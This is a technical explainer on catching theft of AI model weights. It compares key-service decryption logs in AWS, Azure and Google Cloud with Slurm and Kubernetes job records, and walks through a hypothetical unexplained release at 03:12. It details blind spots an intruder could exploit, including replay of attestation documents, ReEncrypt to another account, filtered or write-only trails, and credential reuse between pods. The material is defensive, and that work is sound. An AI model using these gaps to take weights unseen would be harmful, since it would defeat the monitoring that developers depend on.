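# Checking decryption-key releases for AI model weights against scheduled training and inference jobs

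## Encrypted model weights, key releases and authorised jobs

Key-release reconciliation is a way to look for the theft of an AI model. If a developer stores its models encrypted, a machine needs a decryption key each time it loads a model, and the system that releases the keys can log each request it grants. The developer also keeps records of the training runs, research work and inference jobs (which run a finished model to answer users) that it has approved. Reconciliation compares the two sets of records and lists every entry in one that has no match in the other. A key release with no matching job may mean that somebody is decrypting a model for their own purposes.

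The thief's target is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In mid-2025 the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief would want the weights more than the code or the training data because they contain the result of everything that went into training. That includes computing that cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief who had the weights would need only hardware and knowledge of the architecture (the arrangement of the model's computations), which the thief might infer from the weights.

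A stolen copy is also outside the developer's safety controls. Someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards with relatively few additional training examples and keep its full capabilities, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on expert interviews and a workshop. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

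### From the file to the key

It is hard to spot a theft by watching for copies of a model file, because every machine that serves the model needs one and copies move around constantly in normal operation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that nobody can open strongly encrypted weights without the key. They therefore accept storing encrypted weights in less protected places than the machines that run the model, such as ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it yet, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may keep it for years in the hope that the key leaks or the cipher breaks. An investigator therefore needs to find out who obtained the key more than who copied the file.

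A model's weights must be decrypted while it runs, because the computation needs their plain values. According to the paper, methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are too immature for models of this size. Anyone who runs a model from an encrypted copy, whether legitimately or after stealing it, must therefore decrypt it.

The key's small size is another reason to monitor it. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so copying them in bulk is slow and fairly conspicuous. A 256-bit key, the minimum strength RAND asks for, is only 32 bytes. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from poorly guarded storage needs to get only those 32 bytes out of the protected environment, and a limit on outgoing traffic would not stop them.

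Developers usually protect weights with two keys. Under envelope encryption, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as the common case, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key and then encrypts the data key with a master key. The master key stays inside a key service, which is a system, often run by a cloud provider, that holds keys and decrypts or hands over key material only for permitted callers. The encrypted data key can be stored next to the encrypted weights because it is useless on its own. To decrypt the weights, a machine sends the encrypted data key to the service, which decrypts it and sends it back. Each successful request of this kind is a key release. The service handles only a few dozen bytes, instead of the terabytes of weights.

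Under this arrangement, access depends on permission, which a developer can grant, withdraw and log, rather than on possession of a secret. In the paper's terms, "having authorization in the KMS API policy" replaces "knowing the key", where KMS stands for key management system. The paper also advises against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, mainly to limit the damage if one key leaks. Using each key for fewer copies makes reconciliation easier too, because each release then gives more information about which copy somebody was opening.

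### One legitimate load

Suppose a developer wants another copy of its chat model online to serve users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for the loading step. It uses an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the machine whose memory the hardware shields even from the operating system. With a scheduler placed in front, the sequence runs like this:

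1. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines and records where and when they ran, places the job on a host.
2. The host fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key from storage and passes them into the enclave.
3. The enclave opens a secure connection to the key service and sends the encrypted data key together with an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software the machine is running. The hardware produces the statement by measuring the program, the operating system and the boot process. The statement also contains a temporary public key.
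4. The key service verifies the attestation against its policy. If the check succeeds, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again under the temporary public key and returns it. It also logs the release.
5. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in memory and loads the model.

The enclave has no direct connection to the outside, so ordinary programs on the host relay its traffic. Encrypting the data key with the temporary public key prevents those programs from reading it.

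Attestation establishes which software requested the key, but not whether anyone had scheduled that software to run on that host at that hour. The enclave program in the reference design is a generic loader that a developer may use for many different models, so a genuine loader started by the wrong person would produce the same measurements as one started by the scheduler. Confirming that a job was due therefore requires the scheduler's records.

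The reference design covers only inference and leaves training and research out of scope, so extending the sequence to those jobs is an extrapolation. Enclaves are also far from universal. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing (the general name for this kind of hardware protection) and production systems. A developer without enclaves can still use a key service, which then relies on the caller's account and permissions. The key service can log its releases with or without enclaves.

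### What security guidance asks for

On logging, Pattern Labs and Anthropic are brief. They consider three homes for the key service: the cloud provider's own service, a machine that the model's owner controls, and the enclave itself. In all three cases they call it important to log each use of the service to decrypt weights, so that the owner can track down illicit uses. (For especially risky models they also suggest keeping the service offline by default.)

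Elsewhere, the paper describes an attack that shows why such a log is useful. An intruder takes over an administrator's account in the developer's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the master key that protects them. The intruder then edits the access policy slightly to gain permission to decrypt. The key service grants the intruder's request because it is now valid under the policy, but the release should still appear in the log. The paper does not explain how an investigator would tell that entry from the legitimate ones around it, but job records might provide a way.

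RAND's more detailed report defines five security levels, each designed for a more capable class of attacker than the last. At level 2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professional hackers, the developer holds all keys in a key management system and records every sensitive interaction with the weights in a store where entries can be added but not edited. Level 3, which is meant to counter criminal syndicates and insiders, adds automated anomaly detection and manual review of samples, though most of the warning signs listed concern network traffic, such as jumps in throughput or unusually long connections. It also requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights, which gives the developer another record of expected activity.

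Level 4, meant for most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, comes closest to reconciliation. Every communication must fit one of a small set of well-understood behaviours. Anything else raises an alert, and staff then either add the behaviour to the legitimate set or respond to it as a breach. Hardware must also prevent anyone from editing the logs, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. RAND's monitoring measures do not name the job schedule as the standard for comparison, but it is a natural choice because it describes expected behaviour by host and hour. RAND concedes that developers may not be able to monitor all their resources this thoroughly and will have to prioritise. Key releases look like a good place to start, because a model load should produce far fewer key releases than network events.

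However, the same level requires that the key protecting the weights originate inside the enclave and stay there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to mean, in effect, that the key service must run in the enclave. Their logging advice still applies, but the record now begins on the machine that decrypts the weights, and somebody has to get it out without opening a channel through which the weights could leak. The strongest protection for the key may therefore make its use harder to observe. Gekker and colleagues list the lack of monitoring tools that work within such boundaries among the barriers to deployment, along with the complexity of managing keys at scale.

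*AI Security Priorities* calls for security standards to specify detection latency, false positive rates and coverage in a form that outsiders can verify objectively. It does not set target values. For key releases, detection latency would be the time between an illegitimate release and an alert. The false positive rate would be the share of legitimate releases that raise an alarm, and coverage would be the share of decryptions that are logged.

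I would be a mistake to count these three documents as independent votes.

 

[Correction: the sentence above should begin "It would be a mistake".]

Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. Its co-founder Dan Lahav and RAND's Sella Nevo co-wrote both the RAND report and the 2026 agenda. The agenda discloses that Irregular sells security assessments and could profit from the agenda's recommendations. The shared advice to monitor access to weights is sensible, but it rests largely on the judgement of an overlapping group of experts, and none of the three documents supports it with a measured rate of detected thefts.

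### What developers have published

Developers mostly describe their weight security in general terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, lists model weight security as a common element. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises encrypting stored weights with a strong standard such as AES-256.

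In announcing its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models, Anthropic reports more than 100 security controls, some preventive and some for detection. They include requiring two people to authorise access to model weights and limiting how fast data can leave the environments that hold them. The summary in Anthropic's accompanying report lists both measures, along with change management and control over the software on employees' devices.

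Anthropic does not name a check of key releases against scheduled jobs among its measures in these summaries. A separate RAND table of weight-security controls covers encryption, role-based access and isolated storage, but has no entry for such a check or for logging key use. These omissions are weak evidence about actual practice, because the summaries name only four of more than 100 measures and a developer has good reason not to advertise how it detects intruders. The groundwork seems to be advancing. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to production inference. If those systems follow the reference design, an attested key release will precede each loading of the weights.

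### Two assumptions

Comparing key releases with scheduled jobs works only if the log is complete and authentic. An intruder with administrator rights could defeat the check by switching off logging or altering entries before the comparison.

The check also depends on every decryption needing a fresh call to the key service. If software keeps the data key in memory and reuses it, later decryptions leave no log entry. Unlike log tampering, this doesn't require an attacker. An engineer might reuse the key to make restarts faster, and the developer might not notice that the log is now incomplete. A thief can also use an unencrypted copy of the weights without requesting a key, so the log would miss that too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such copies may survive from before the developer encrypted the model, or in insecure backups.

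In this hypothetical example, both assumptions hold. The scheduler places an inference job on host A for 02:00, and the key service logs a release to host A at 02:04. At 03:12 it logs another release of the same model's key, this time to host B. The account is valid and the attestation passes, but the scheduler has no job due on host B until the morning. The release looks routine in the key log, and the schedule alone shows only an idle machine. Comparing the two reveals that the release matches no scheduled job, so someone on the security team has to find out who loaded the model at 03:12.

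## What a key service writes down about each release

The 03:12 release to host B would leave one entry in the key service's log. How much an investigator could learn from it depends partly on the provider and partly on choices the developer made when first encrypting the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes complete sample entries, so its key service, AWS KMS, is a good example. A caller decrypts a data key with the Decrypt operation, and a separate AWS service, CloudTrail, logs the request.

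### One Decrypt entry

The documentation page AWS's *Decrypt* contains an entry for a successful request by a user named Alice. These are the fields that matter most for reconciliation:

| Field | Content in the sample | Helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time (`eventTime`) | 20 May 2025, 20:45:00 UTC | The time |
| Caller identity (`userIdentity`) | A user account named Alice | The host, and sometimes the job |
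| Source address (`sourceIPAddress`) | 192.0.2.0 | The host |
| Key identifier (`keyId`) | The full name of a master key | The model, if the master key protects only one |
| Encryption context (`encryptionContext`) | Department: Engineering; Project: Alpha | The model, if the developer chose the labels well |
| Request identifier (`requestID`) | A long string of letters and digits | Nothing by itself |

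The time is the most dependable of these. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, it is when the request finished, by the clock of the Amazon machine that handled it. An intruder who controls host B therefore can't change the recorded time by changing the host's clock. But if the scheduler's own clock drifts or the scheduler records local time, the two records will disagree for innocent reasons.

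Alice's entry is not typical of a model load, because a machine would normally use a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited period. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows that the identity field then contains the role, a session name and the time AWS issued the temporary credentials. A server rented from EC2, AWS's computing service, uses its instance ID as the session name, according to Elastic's detection rule *AWS EC2 Instance Interaction with IAM Service*. In some setups, the developer can also trace the identity to a job through records it keeps elsewhere.

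The session name shows which machine received the credentials, but an intruder may have copied them to another machine. AWS describes a policy that blocks requests from any address other than that of the instance that received the credentials. Without such a policy, an entry could name host A even though the request came from host B.

The source address might show the difference, but machines behind a shared gateway appear under the same address, and cloud providers reassign addresses over time. If an AWS service makes the request on a customer's behalf, the address field may contain only the service's name or "AWS Internal".

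The key identifier refers to the master key. The entry doesn't show which data key the caller decrypted, because AWS omits both the encrypted data key and the decrypted result. If one master key protects the data keys of ten models, the identifier will be the same for all ten.

The key service generates the request identifier itself, so the identifier means nothing to the scheduler. It becomes useful if the loading program saves it. AWS returns the identifier to the caller, and a loader that recorded it beside its job number would give investigators an exact link between the two records. (A thief's program could record any job number it liked.)

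None of these fields shows why the caller wanted the key. The entry has no place for a job number and doesn't show whether anyone had scheduled the work. It also doesn't show how long the caller kept the data key or how many copies of the weights the caller decrypted with it.

### Which entries count as releases

CloudTrail logs some failed Decrypt requests as well as successful ones. The failed requests carry an error code, and a program that counts releases has to exclude them, though they may still be worth reading as signs of an intruder trying keys. According to AWS, if someone in a different AWS account asks to use the key and AWS refuses, only the caller's account receives the entry, so the key's owner doesn't see it. A successful request from another account produces an entry in both accounts. The two entries have different event IDs but share another identifier, which a developer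 that owns both accounts can use to avoid counting the release twice.

Some other operations deserve the same attention as Decrypt. GenerateDataKey creates a data key and returns it in usable form with an encrypted copy. A training job might call it when saving a new version of a model, and the machine that encrypts those weights then holds their key without having called Decrypt.

ReEncrypt decrypts data inside the key service and encrypts it again, possibly under a different master key, as AWS's *ReEncrypt* explains. The caller never receives the data key, but an intruder with the right permissions could re-encrypt it under a master key in their own account and decrypt it there. The developer's log would contain the ReEncrypt request, while the later Decrypt entry would go to the intruder's account, so a reconciliation program that looks only for Decrypt would miss the theft.

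### What attestation adds

A request that includes an attestation document leaves better evidence. For AWS Nitro Enclaves, CloudTrail also records the enclave's identifier (the module ID) and a digest of its program image. AWS documents both fields in *Logging API calls for the Nitro Enclaves with Amazon CloudTrail*.

The module ID appears to contain the host's identifier. AWS's example is `i-abc12345def67890a-enc9876abcd543210ef12`, and everything before `-enc` has the form of an EC2 instance ID. AWS labels the string only as the enclave's ID, but according to the documentation of Prowler, a cloud security scanner, it embeds the parent instance's ID. Because the module ID comes from a signed document, it is stronger evidence of the host than a session name or an address. For the release at 03:12, the security team could use it to look up host B in the schedule without first working out which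 machine had been using a given address.

The image digest identifies the enclave's software. With a generic loader like the one in the reference design, the digest would often be the same for every legitimate load and would identify neither the model nor the job. It is more useful for detecting unauthorized software. An all-zero digest also needs explaining, because enclaves produce one when started in debug mode, and according to Prowler, such an enclave protects the key no better than no enclave.

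These details appear only if the request contained a signed attestation document, according to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*. On a fleet where every model load should come from an enclave, a record without them is a reason to investigate.

In September 2025, AWS extended attestation from enclaves to whole EC2 instances and connected it to the key service (AWS, 2025). This includes instances with GPUs and other AI chips, which large models run on. The logged details vary with the attestation method, so a developer that attests whole instances shouldn't assume that its log entries will contain a module ID and an image digest.

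### A job number in the attestation document

An attestation document has two fields that the enclave's own program can fill, the nonce and the user data. A developer could put a job number in one of them, and the hardware would sign it along with the rest of the document. This seems to tie the key release to a job.

Putting the job number in the nonce or the user data wouldn't work with AWS's key service as it stands. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* that the key service does not use either field, so it would release the key whether the job number was right, wrong or missing. AWS's sample log entries don't contain the two fields either, so the number would not reach the log unless the developer recorded it separately.

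Trail of Bits also found that the key service accepts attestation documents up to five minutes old and that nothing ties a document cryptographically to the rest of the request. Suppose an enclave on host A produces a document at 02:04 to load a chat model. A malicious program on the host that can read the enclave's traffic can attach the same document to other requests until 02:09, choosing a different master key or operation each time. The program can't read the encrypted results, but each accepted request would add a log entry with that enclave's module ID, even though the enclave never sent the request.

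An attested entry shows that a genuine enclave produced a document within the previous five minutes, and that only the holder of that enclave's private key can read the response. It doesn't prove that the enclave asked for this particular data key. For reconciliation, the likely result is misleading entries rather than stolen weights. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave itself open an encrypted connection to the key service, so that the host can't see the document or alter the request. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design requires this. Trail of Bits notes that an insider at AWS could theoretically still do so, because the encrypted connection probably ends before the hardware that holds the master keys.

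### Why the encryption context names a file

The encryption context is a better source of information that the key service has checked. It is an optional set of labels, such as "Project: Alpha", that a developer supplies when encrypting data. AWS's *Encryption context* explains that the key service binds the labels to the encrypted data, so a caller must supply exactly the same labels to decrypt it. The labels are not secret, and CloudTrail logs them in readable form. RSA Conference, which runs security events, describes the same rule for cloud key services in general and calls the labels additional authenticated data.

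The encryption context makes up for the missing data key in the log. If the developer encrypts each model's data key with the model's name and version as the context, a thief can't disguise one model as another by supplying a different label, because the decryption would fail. The context in a successful entry must therefore be the one attached to the data key that the caller decrypted. This helps identify the model only if the developer chose specific labels, since one like "Department: Engineering" would apply equally to every model.

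The same rule explains why the context usually identifies a file and not a job. A developer encrypts a finished model once and may load it thousands of times over the following months. Every load must supply the original context, which the developer chose before anyone knew the job numbers. A loader that added its own job number would get an error. AWS therefore recommends labels that describe the data, such as part of a file path.

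The developer could get around this by wrapping the data key (encrypting it with another key) separately for each job. Before the scheduler starts job 8812, for example, a launching program asks the key service to ReEncrypt the data key under the same master key, with "job: 8812" added to the context. The program then gives the new copy to the assigned host. The host can open that copy only by supplying the job number, which the key service checks against the wrapped copy and records in the log. The encrypted weights stay as they are.

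An investigator could then look up the job directly instead of inferring it from the host and the time. The key service would still check only that the labels match, not whether job 8812 exists or has already finished. A thief who obtained the original wrapped copy could also use it with its original context, unless the developer restricted access to that copy.

Using ReEncrypt also creates a security risk. Trail of Bits notes that ReEncrypt does not support attestation, and advises designing systems that do not need to use it on data keys. The launching program would hold a powerful permission that the key service could not limit to approved software, and an intruder who took over the program could produce a properly labelled copy for their own job.

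### When storage asks for the key

In the cases so far, the machine loading the model calls the key service. If a developer leaves encryption to Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, S3 requests the key whenever somebody reads an encrypted file and returns the decrypted contents. The context normally identifies the file, which helps with reconciliation.

With S3 Bucket Keys, a cost-saving option, S3 obtains a temporary key for a whole bucket (a storage area that may contain many files) and reuses it for a limited time. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, this can cut the cost of key requests by up to 99%. The log then names the bucket instead of the file, and later reads that use the temporary key cause no key-service request.

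S3 fetches a key at least once for each requester, so that the log records the requester's access. But AWS has since allowed different sessions of the same role to share a key if their permissions match. If 200 inference hosts use one role, a single release could cover model loads on many of them. The log would then be incomplete because of a standard setting that an engineer might switch on to reduce a bill. A developer that wants to count model loads from key releases would need to leave this setting off for its weights or use S3's separate log of file reads.

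### Volume and missing entries

Companies use key services for much more than model weights, and the services mostly log routine encryption and decryption. AWS's *Logging management events* (2025) reports that operations such as Encrypt, Decrypt and GenerateDataKey make up more than 99% of key-service events. Actions such as disabling or deleting a key typically account for less than 0.5%. These figures are for AWS customers in general, and an AI developer's could differ.

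To save money, AWS customers can leave key-service events out of a trail, a configured stream of log entries delivered to storage. The first copy of these events in each region is free, but further copies cost extra, and a company may run several trails for different teams. AWS's *Launch*, the post that introduced the option, recommends keeping the events on one trail and filtering them out of the others, which does no harm to reconciliation.

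If somebody applies CloudTrail's filter for excluding key-service events to the only trail the security team reads, the team won't see releases of the weight keys. The filter is all-or-nothing, so a company can't discard the routine events from its storage systems and keep those releases. AWS warns that the setting can obscure the use of keys, and that switching it off doesn't bring back the events the trail missed. CloudTrail logs the change of setting, so a team that receives no key-service events for an hour should look for that entry before concluding that nobody loaded a model.

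Releases can also go unrecorded if a trail records only "write" events. AWS classes Decrypt as a "read" event because it changes nothing in the account. This gap is harder to notice because the trail still shows someone disabling a master key, so key-service logging appears to be on. The 03:12 release would be missing from the trail and would raise no alarm.

### How soon the entry arrives

Even a complete log is a few minutes behind. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes after a request but doesn't guarantee it. Sam Cox of the security company Tracebit measured the delay in the company's own accounts over a week and found an average of about two and a half minutes, with 99% of events arriving within just over five (*How fast is CloudTrail today?*, 2023). Fewer than one event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the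 slowest took more than 16 hours. Cox could find nothing unusual about the events that arrived hours late.

The delay also depended on how busy a region was. In Tracebit's quietest region, almost every event took five minutes, apparently because CloudTrail collects events for that long before writing a file. Cox says an attacker who wanted to delay detection as long as possible would choose a region the company rarely uses. These figures are from one company in 2023, though AWS's current guidance is consistent with them.

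A delay of a few minutes is short enough for an investigation but far too long to stop the release. By the time an alert based on these files arrived, the thief could have sent the key elsewhere, though they might not have finished copying the weights.

Because entries can arrive late, a release at 03:12 may still be missing from the log at 03:20, so the program that compares releases with jobs has to check the same period again later. CloudTrail can mark a late event with the reason for the delay. The program must also remove duplicates, because AWS designed CloudTrail to deliver each event at least once and it occasionally delivers one twice. The copies normally share an event ID. Otherwise, one legitimate load could look like two releases for a single job.

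### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's equivalent service, Azure Key Vault, keeps a broadly similar record. According to *Cloud forensics* (Dreymann, Azed and P., 2025), it includes the time, the caller's address and identity, the operation, the address of the requested item and a code showing whether the request succeeded. When a caller retrieves a stored secret, the item's address contains the secret's name, so a data key stored as a secret would be easy to identify.

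The services differ mainly in their default settings. AWS records key use unless a customer filters it out, whereas an Azure customer must enable logging for each vault, directly or through a general policy. Dreymann and colleagues, who write for Microsoft's incident response team, report that attacks on vaults often leave little evidence when logging is off. They add that misuse is hard to detect even with logs, because retrieving a secret is routine. Google Cloud KMS records decryptions in its Data Access audit logs, which customers generally have to switch on. Its entries give the time, the calling account, the operation and the key. Neither Azure nor Google has a standard field for the job that needed the key.

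## What counts as an authorised job, and where it is recorded

An investigator has to look in the developer's own records for the job behind a key release. A training run ends after hours or weeks, and a batch scheduler such as Slurm records it. An inference service runs indefinitely, and a developer would more likely manage it with Kubernetes, which keeps a chosen number of copies of a program running across many machines. These two open-source systems record quite different things.

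### A training run in Slurm

SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that reads Slurm's accounting records, lists more than 100 fields. The most useful for reconciliation are the user who ran the job, the hosts it ran on, its submission, start and end times, and the number of restarts. If a host's failure killed the job, Slurm also records which host failed. An investigator can use these fields to check whether a job was running on a given host at a given time.

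Which model a job uses is harder to establish because Slurm has no field for it. Slurm keeps the full command that submitted the job, which may include the model's name. But the command may only name a script, and Slurm saves the script only if an administrator has turned that option on. A developer could write the model's name in the job's comment, but an administrative command can change the comment later.

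When a job has restarted, the investigator has to ask Slurm explicitly for the earlier runs, because it shows only the latest by default. Suppose job 8812 starts on 64 hosts at 22:00, loses a host at 01:30 and restarts at 01:40 with a replacement. If each host requests the key once per start, the key log contains 128 releases, but the 64 from 22:00 would seem to match no job in Slurm's default output. Slurm also resets the submission time when it requeues a job, so the original time appears only in the older record.

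Job numbers are not unique, because Slurm starts numbering over after reaching a maximum. Each run also has a globally unique identifier, the SLUID, which changes when the job restarts or changes size. A developer that wraps a data key for each job could use the SLUID as the label, but would need to wrap the key again after every restart.

SchedMD also warns that searching by host is unreliable if somebody adds or removes hosts while jobs are running, which is normal on a cloud fleet. It is probably safer to fetch every job for the period and check the host lists afterwards. This also avoids querying Slurm separately for each release, since too many queries can slow its database or make it unavailable.

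### An inference service in Kubernetes

An engineer who wants to run 40 copies of a chat model on Kubernetes usually writes one Deployment rather than submitting 40 jobs. A Deployment is a short description of the service that includes the desired number of copies, and Kubernetes creates and replaces copies to match it. Each copy runs in a pod, which is one or more containers placed together on a host. Kubernetes gives each pod a name and a unique identifier, and records which host (or "node") it is on.

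The pod's entry disappears from the cluster when Kubernetes deletes the pod, so an investigator trying to explain last night's key releases needs the audit log, which shows who did what, when, to which object and from where. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the software logs nothing until an administrator supplies a policy file, which also sets the level of detail. At the "Metadata" level, an entry would show that an account changed a Deployment but not the new number of copies, because that level leaves out the body of the request, which contains the number.

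Host assignments are also easy to miss. The scheduler assigns a pod to a host through a subresource of the pod, and a policy rule for pods doesn't match their subresources. Unless the policy also has a broader rule, a cluster could log the creation of every pod without logging which hosts they were assigned to.

Even a good policy doesn't guarantee a complete log. If a developer sends audit events to a remote system, Kubernetes by default holds up to 10,000 in a buffer and drops events when the buffer overflows. Overflow is most likely when the cluster is busy, perhaps because many new copies are starting at once. If the events for those copies are dropped, their key releases will have no matching pods in the log. In a stricter mode, Kubernetes refuses any request it cannot log on arrival, but a logging fault could then prevent the developer from starting new copies.

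The user named in an audit entry is often software. For example, in a 2022 entry posted on the Kubernetes discussion forum under the title *If HPA is not enabled*, the user who deletes a pod is `replicaset-controller`, a component of Kubernetes. Broadcom's *How to Check the Ownership of a Pod in Kubernetes* explains how to trace a pod to its owner, which is often a ReplicaSet (an object that maintains a set of identical pods), and then to the Deployment that owns the ReplicaSet. The investigator can then search the audit log for the person or program that last changed the Deployment.

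### Three meanings of "authorised"

The only human decision behind a key release may be the last change to a Deployment, which may be weeks old. Whether that change is enough to authorise the release depends on how the developer defines "authorised".

The strictest meaning of "authorised" is that a person approved the particular run. RAND's level 3 already has a similar requirement, that several people approve each full copy of the weights. Slurm records which user ran a job, but that is not an approval, so the developer would have to keep approvals in another system, such as a ticket queue or a code review tool. For reconciliation, each approval should state the model, the number of hosts and the period it covers.

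Approving every run is impractical for an inference service that grows and shrinks with demand. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes a controller that changes the desired number of copies between a configured minimum and maximum, without anyone approving each new copy. Red Hat's *HorizontalPodAutoscaler [autoscaling/v2]* lists the maximum as a required setting, so every service that uses this controller has a written limit. For such a service, "authorised" means that a standing policy allows it to run that many copies.

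Under the loosest definition, a job is authorised if the scheduler accepted the request. Acceptance shows only that the account had permission to submit the job and that the request was valid. This definition is also the easiest to check, because the record already exists.

Each meaning leads to a different test for a key release:

| Meaning of "authorised" | Where to look | Test for a key release |
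|---|---|---|
| A person approved this run | Approval system, then the scheduler | Does an approval cover this model, this job and this time? |
| A standing policy allows the service | Service settings and pod records | Does the pod belong to the service, and is the number of copies within the limit? |
| The scheduler accepted the request | Scheduler only | Was any job on this host at this time? |

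In a variation on the 03:12 release to host B, the scheduler shows a job on that host, submitted from a researcher's account at 03:05. If acceptance by the scheduler is enough to authorise a job, the release matches and nobody looks further. Under the standing policy for the chat service, the release doesn't match, because the job isn't part of that service. If the developer requires approval for each run, the release matches only if somebody approved the job.

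The standing policy can miss unauthorised copies. Suppose it allows between 20 and 60 copies of the chat model and 35 are running. If an intruder gets the service to start a 36th, that copy passes the test, as would the next 24. The investigator can't check whether the 36th copy was due at 03:12, because nobody schedules individual copies.

A developer will probably need both stricter definitions of an authorised job, with individual approval for training and research jobs and a standing policy for inference. Acceptance by the scheduler is a poor definition of authorisation, although checking key releases against accepted jobs can still expose a thief who bypasses the scheduler completely.

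### From a pod to the caller in the key log

To apply any of these tests, the investigator has to work out which job requested the key. On a Slurm cluster the link is usually the host and the time. Kubernetes clusters can do better with workload identity, an arrangement in which a program proves which workload it belongs to and receives temporary credentials in return. In 2023 AWS introduced a version called EKS Pod Identity for EKS, its managed Kubernetes service. Datadog Security Labs' *Deep dive into the new Amazon EKS Pod Identity feature* (2023) examines how it works. For a model load, the sequence would be:

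1. Kubernetes starts a pod under a service account, which is an identity for programs, and gives the pod a signed token.
2. A program in the pod passes the token to an agent on the same host, and the agent sends it to AWS.
3. AWS looks up the role that the developer has linked to the service account and issues temporary credentials for it. CloudTrail logs this step as an AssumeRole entry.
4. The program uses the credentials to ask the key service to decrypt the data key, and CloudTrail logs a Decrypt entry.

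The details of the pod are in the AssumeRole entry. AWS attaches six session tags, which are labels on the temporary credentials:

- the cluster's full AWS identifier
- the cluster's name
- the namespace (a subdivision of the cluster)
- the service account
- the pod's name
- the pod's unique identifier

AWS records session tags in the parameters of the request to assume a role. It doesn't include them in the caller fields for later requests such as Decrypt, so an investigator who reads only the key-service entries won't see them.

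*EKS Role Unchaining* (2024), by the cloud security company Mitiga, shows how to connect the Decrypt and AssumeRole entries. Both contain the access key ID, a non-secret identifier for the temporary credentials. Mitiga's example traces a change to a database, but key-service entries contain the same field. The investigator takes the access key ID from the Decrypt entry, finds the AssumeRole entry that records its issue and reads the pod's identifier from the tags. The Kubernetes audit log then links the pod to its host and its Deployment. AWS sometimes leaves the access key ID blank for security reasons, but the investigator can then narrow the search by when the credentials were issued.

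The Decrypt entry can also include the pod's name as part of the session name. According to AWS's *AssumedRoleUser*, the session name consists of `eks`, the cluster's name, the pod's name and a random identifier. But in Datadog Security Labs' sample, the pod's name is shortened from `pod-with-aws-access` to `pod-with-a`. Pods from the same Deployment usually differ only in the last few characters of their names, which shortening removes, so the unique identifier in the tags is a more reliable way to tell them apart.

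For some customers, AWS can copy tags into later entries. AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys* describes this option for CloudTrail Lake, a searchable event store, and the option seems to cover the key service. The copied tags don't reach ordinary trails, and a tag may be missing if AWS didn't need it to decide whether to allow the request. AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to its *CloudTrail Lake availability change*.

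None of the six tags contains a job number, and Pod Identity doesn't let developers add others. However, AWS has a label called the source identity that carries over into later entries. Once set, it can't be changed during a session, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. AWS designed it to name the original user, but a launching program that itself obtained credentials for each job might be able to put the job number there. The number would then appear in the Decrypt entry, though it would only be as trustworthy as the launching program.

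A developer may keep its keys in a separate AWS account from its clusters. Since June 2025, Pod Identity has been able to assume a second role in another account, and AWS passes the six tags along. The investigator must then follow two AssumeRole entries and needs the logs of both accounts.

### Where the trail ends

If a pod uses its host's identity, the Decrypt entry identifies the host and its role but not the pod. Every EKS host has its own role, and AWS warns that pods can use it too unless the developer restricts access to the service on the host that provides the role's credentials. If six pods were running on host B at 03:12, any of them could have made the request.

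These entries can at least be recognised, because AWS adds a marker, `ec2RoleDelivery`, when the credentials came from the host's own credential service. If every model load on a cluster should use Pod Identity, a weight-key release with this marker is suspicious even if a job was running on the host.

Sharing a role between jobs does less damage, provided that each pod gets its own session. AWS supports sharing, and its *PodIdentityAssociation* mentions using one role across multiple applications. All the Decrypt entries then name the same role, but the tags in the AssumeRole entries still distinguish the pods. Mitiga could recover only the namespace, the service account and a clue to the cluster when pods got their credentials through AWS's older method, IAM Roles for Service Accounts. If 200 inference pods run under one service account, those details are the same for all of them. The tags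 are also lost if a developer switches them off, which AWS suggests when the tags and access policies together exceed a size limit.

Slurm's Exclusive field records whether a job had its hosts to itself. If the job did, the host and the time of the key release identify it. If several jobs shared the host, the investigator needs other evidence, such as a separate role for each job.

Even a complete trail can lead to the wrong pod. AWS says containers are not a security boundary, because pods on the same host share an operating-system kernel. An intruder who breaks out of one pod may be able to take another pod's token or credentials, and the tags would then identify that other pod. The agent doesn't prevent this. Datadog Security Labs manually made the call that exchanges a token for credentials from the host, although AWS's *AssumeRoleForPodIdentity* says only the agent uses that call.

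An intruder with enough cluster permissions might not need to break into a pod, because they could create a token tied to it. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* gives a command for this. If AWS accepted the token, it would presumably tag the resulting credentials with that pod's details, wherever the intruder was using them. The token also names the pod's host, but Kubernetes doesn't verify the host when someone presents the token.

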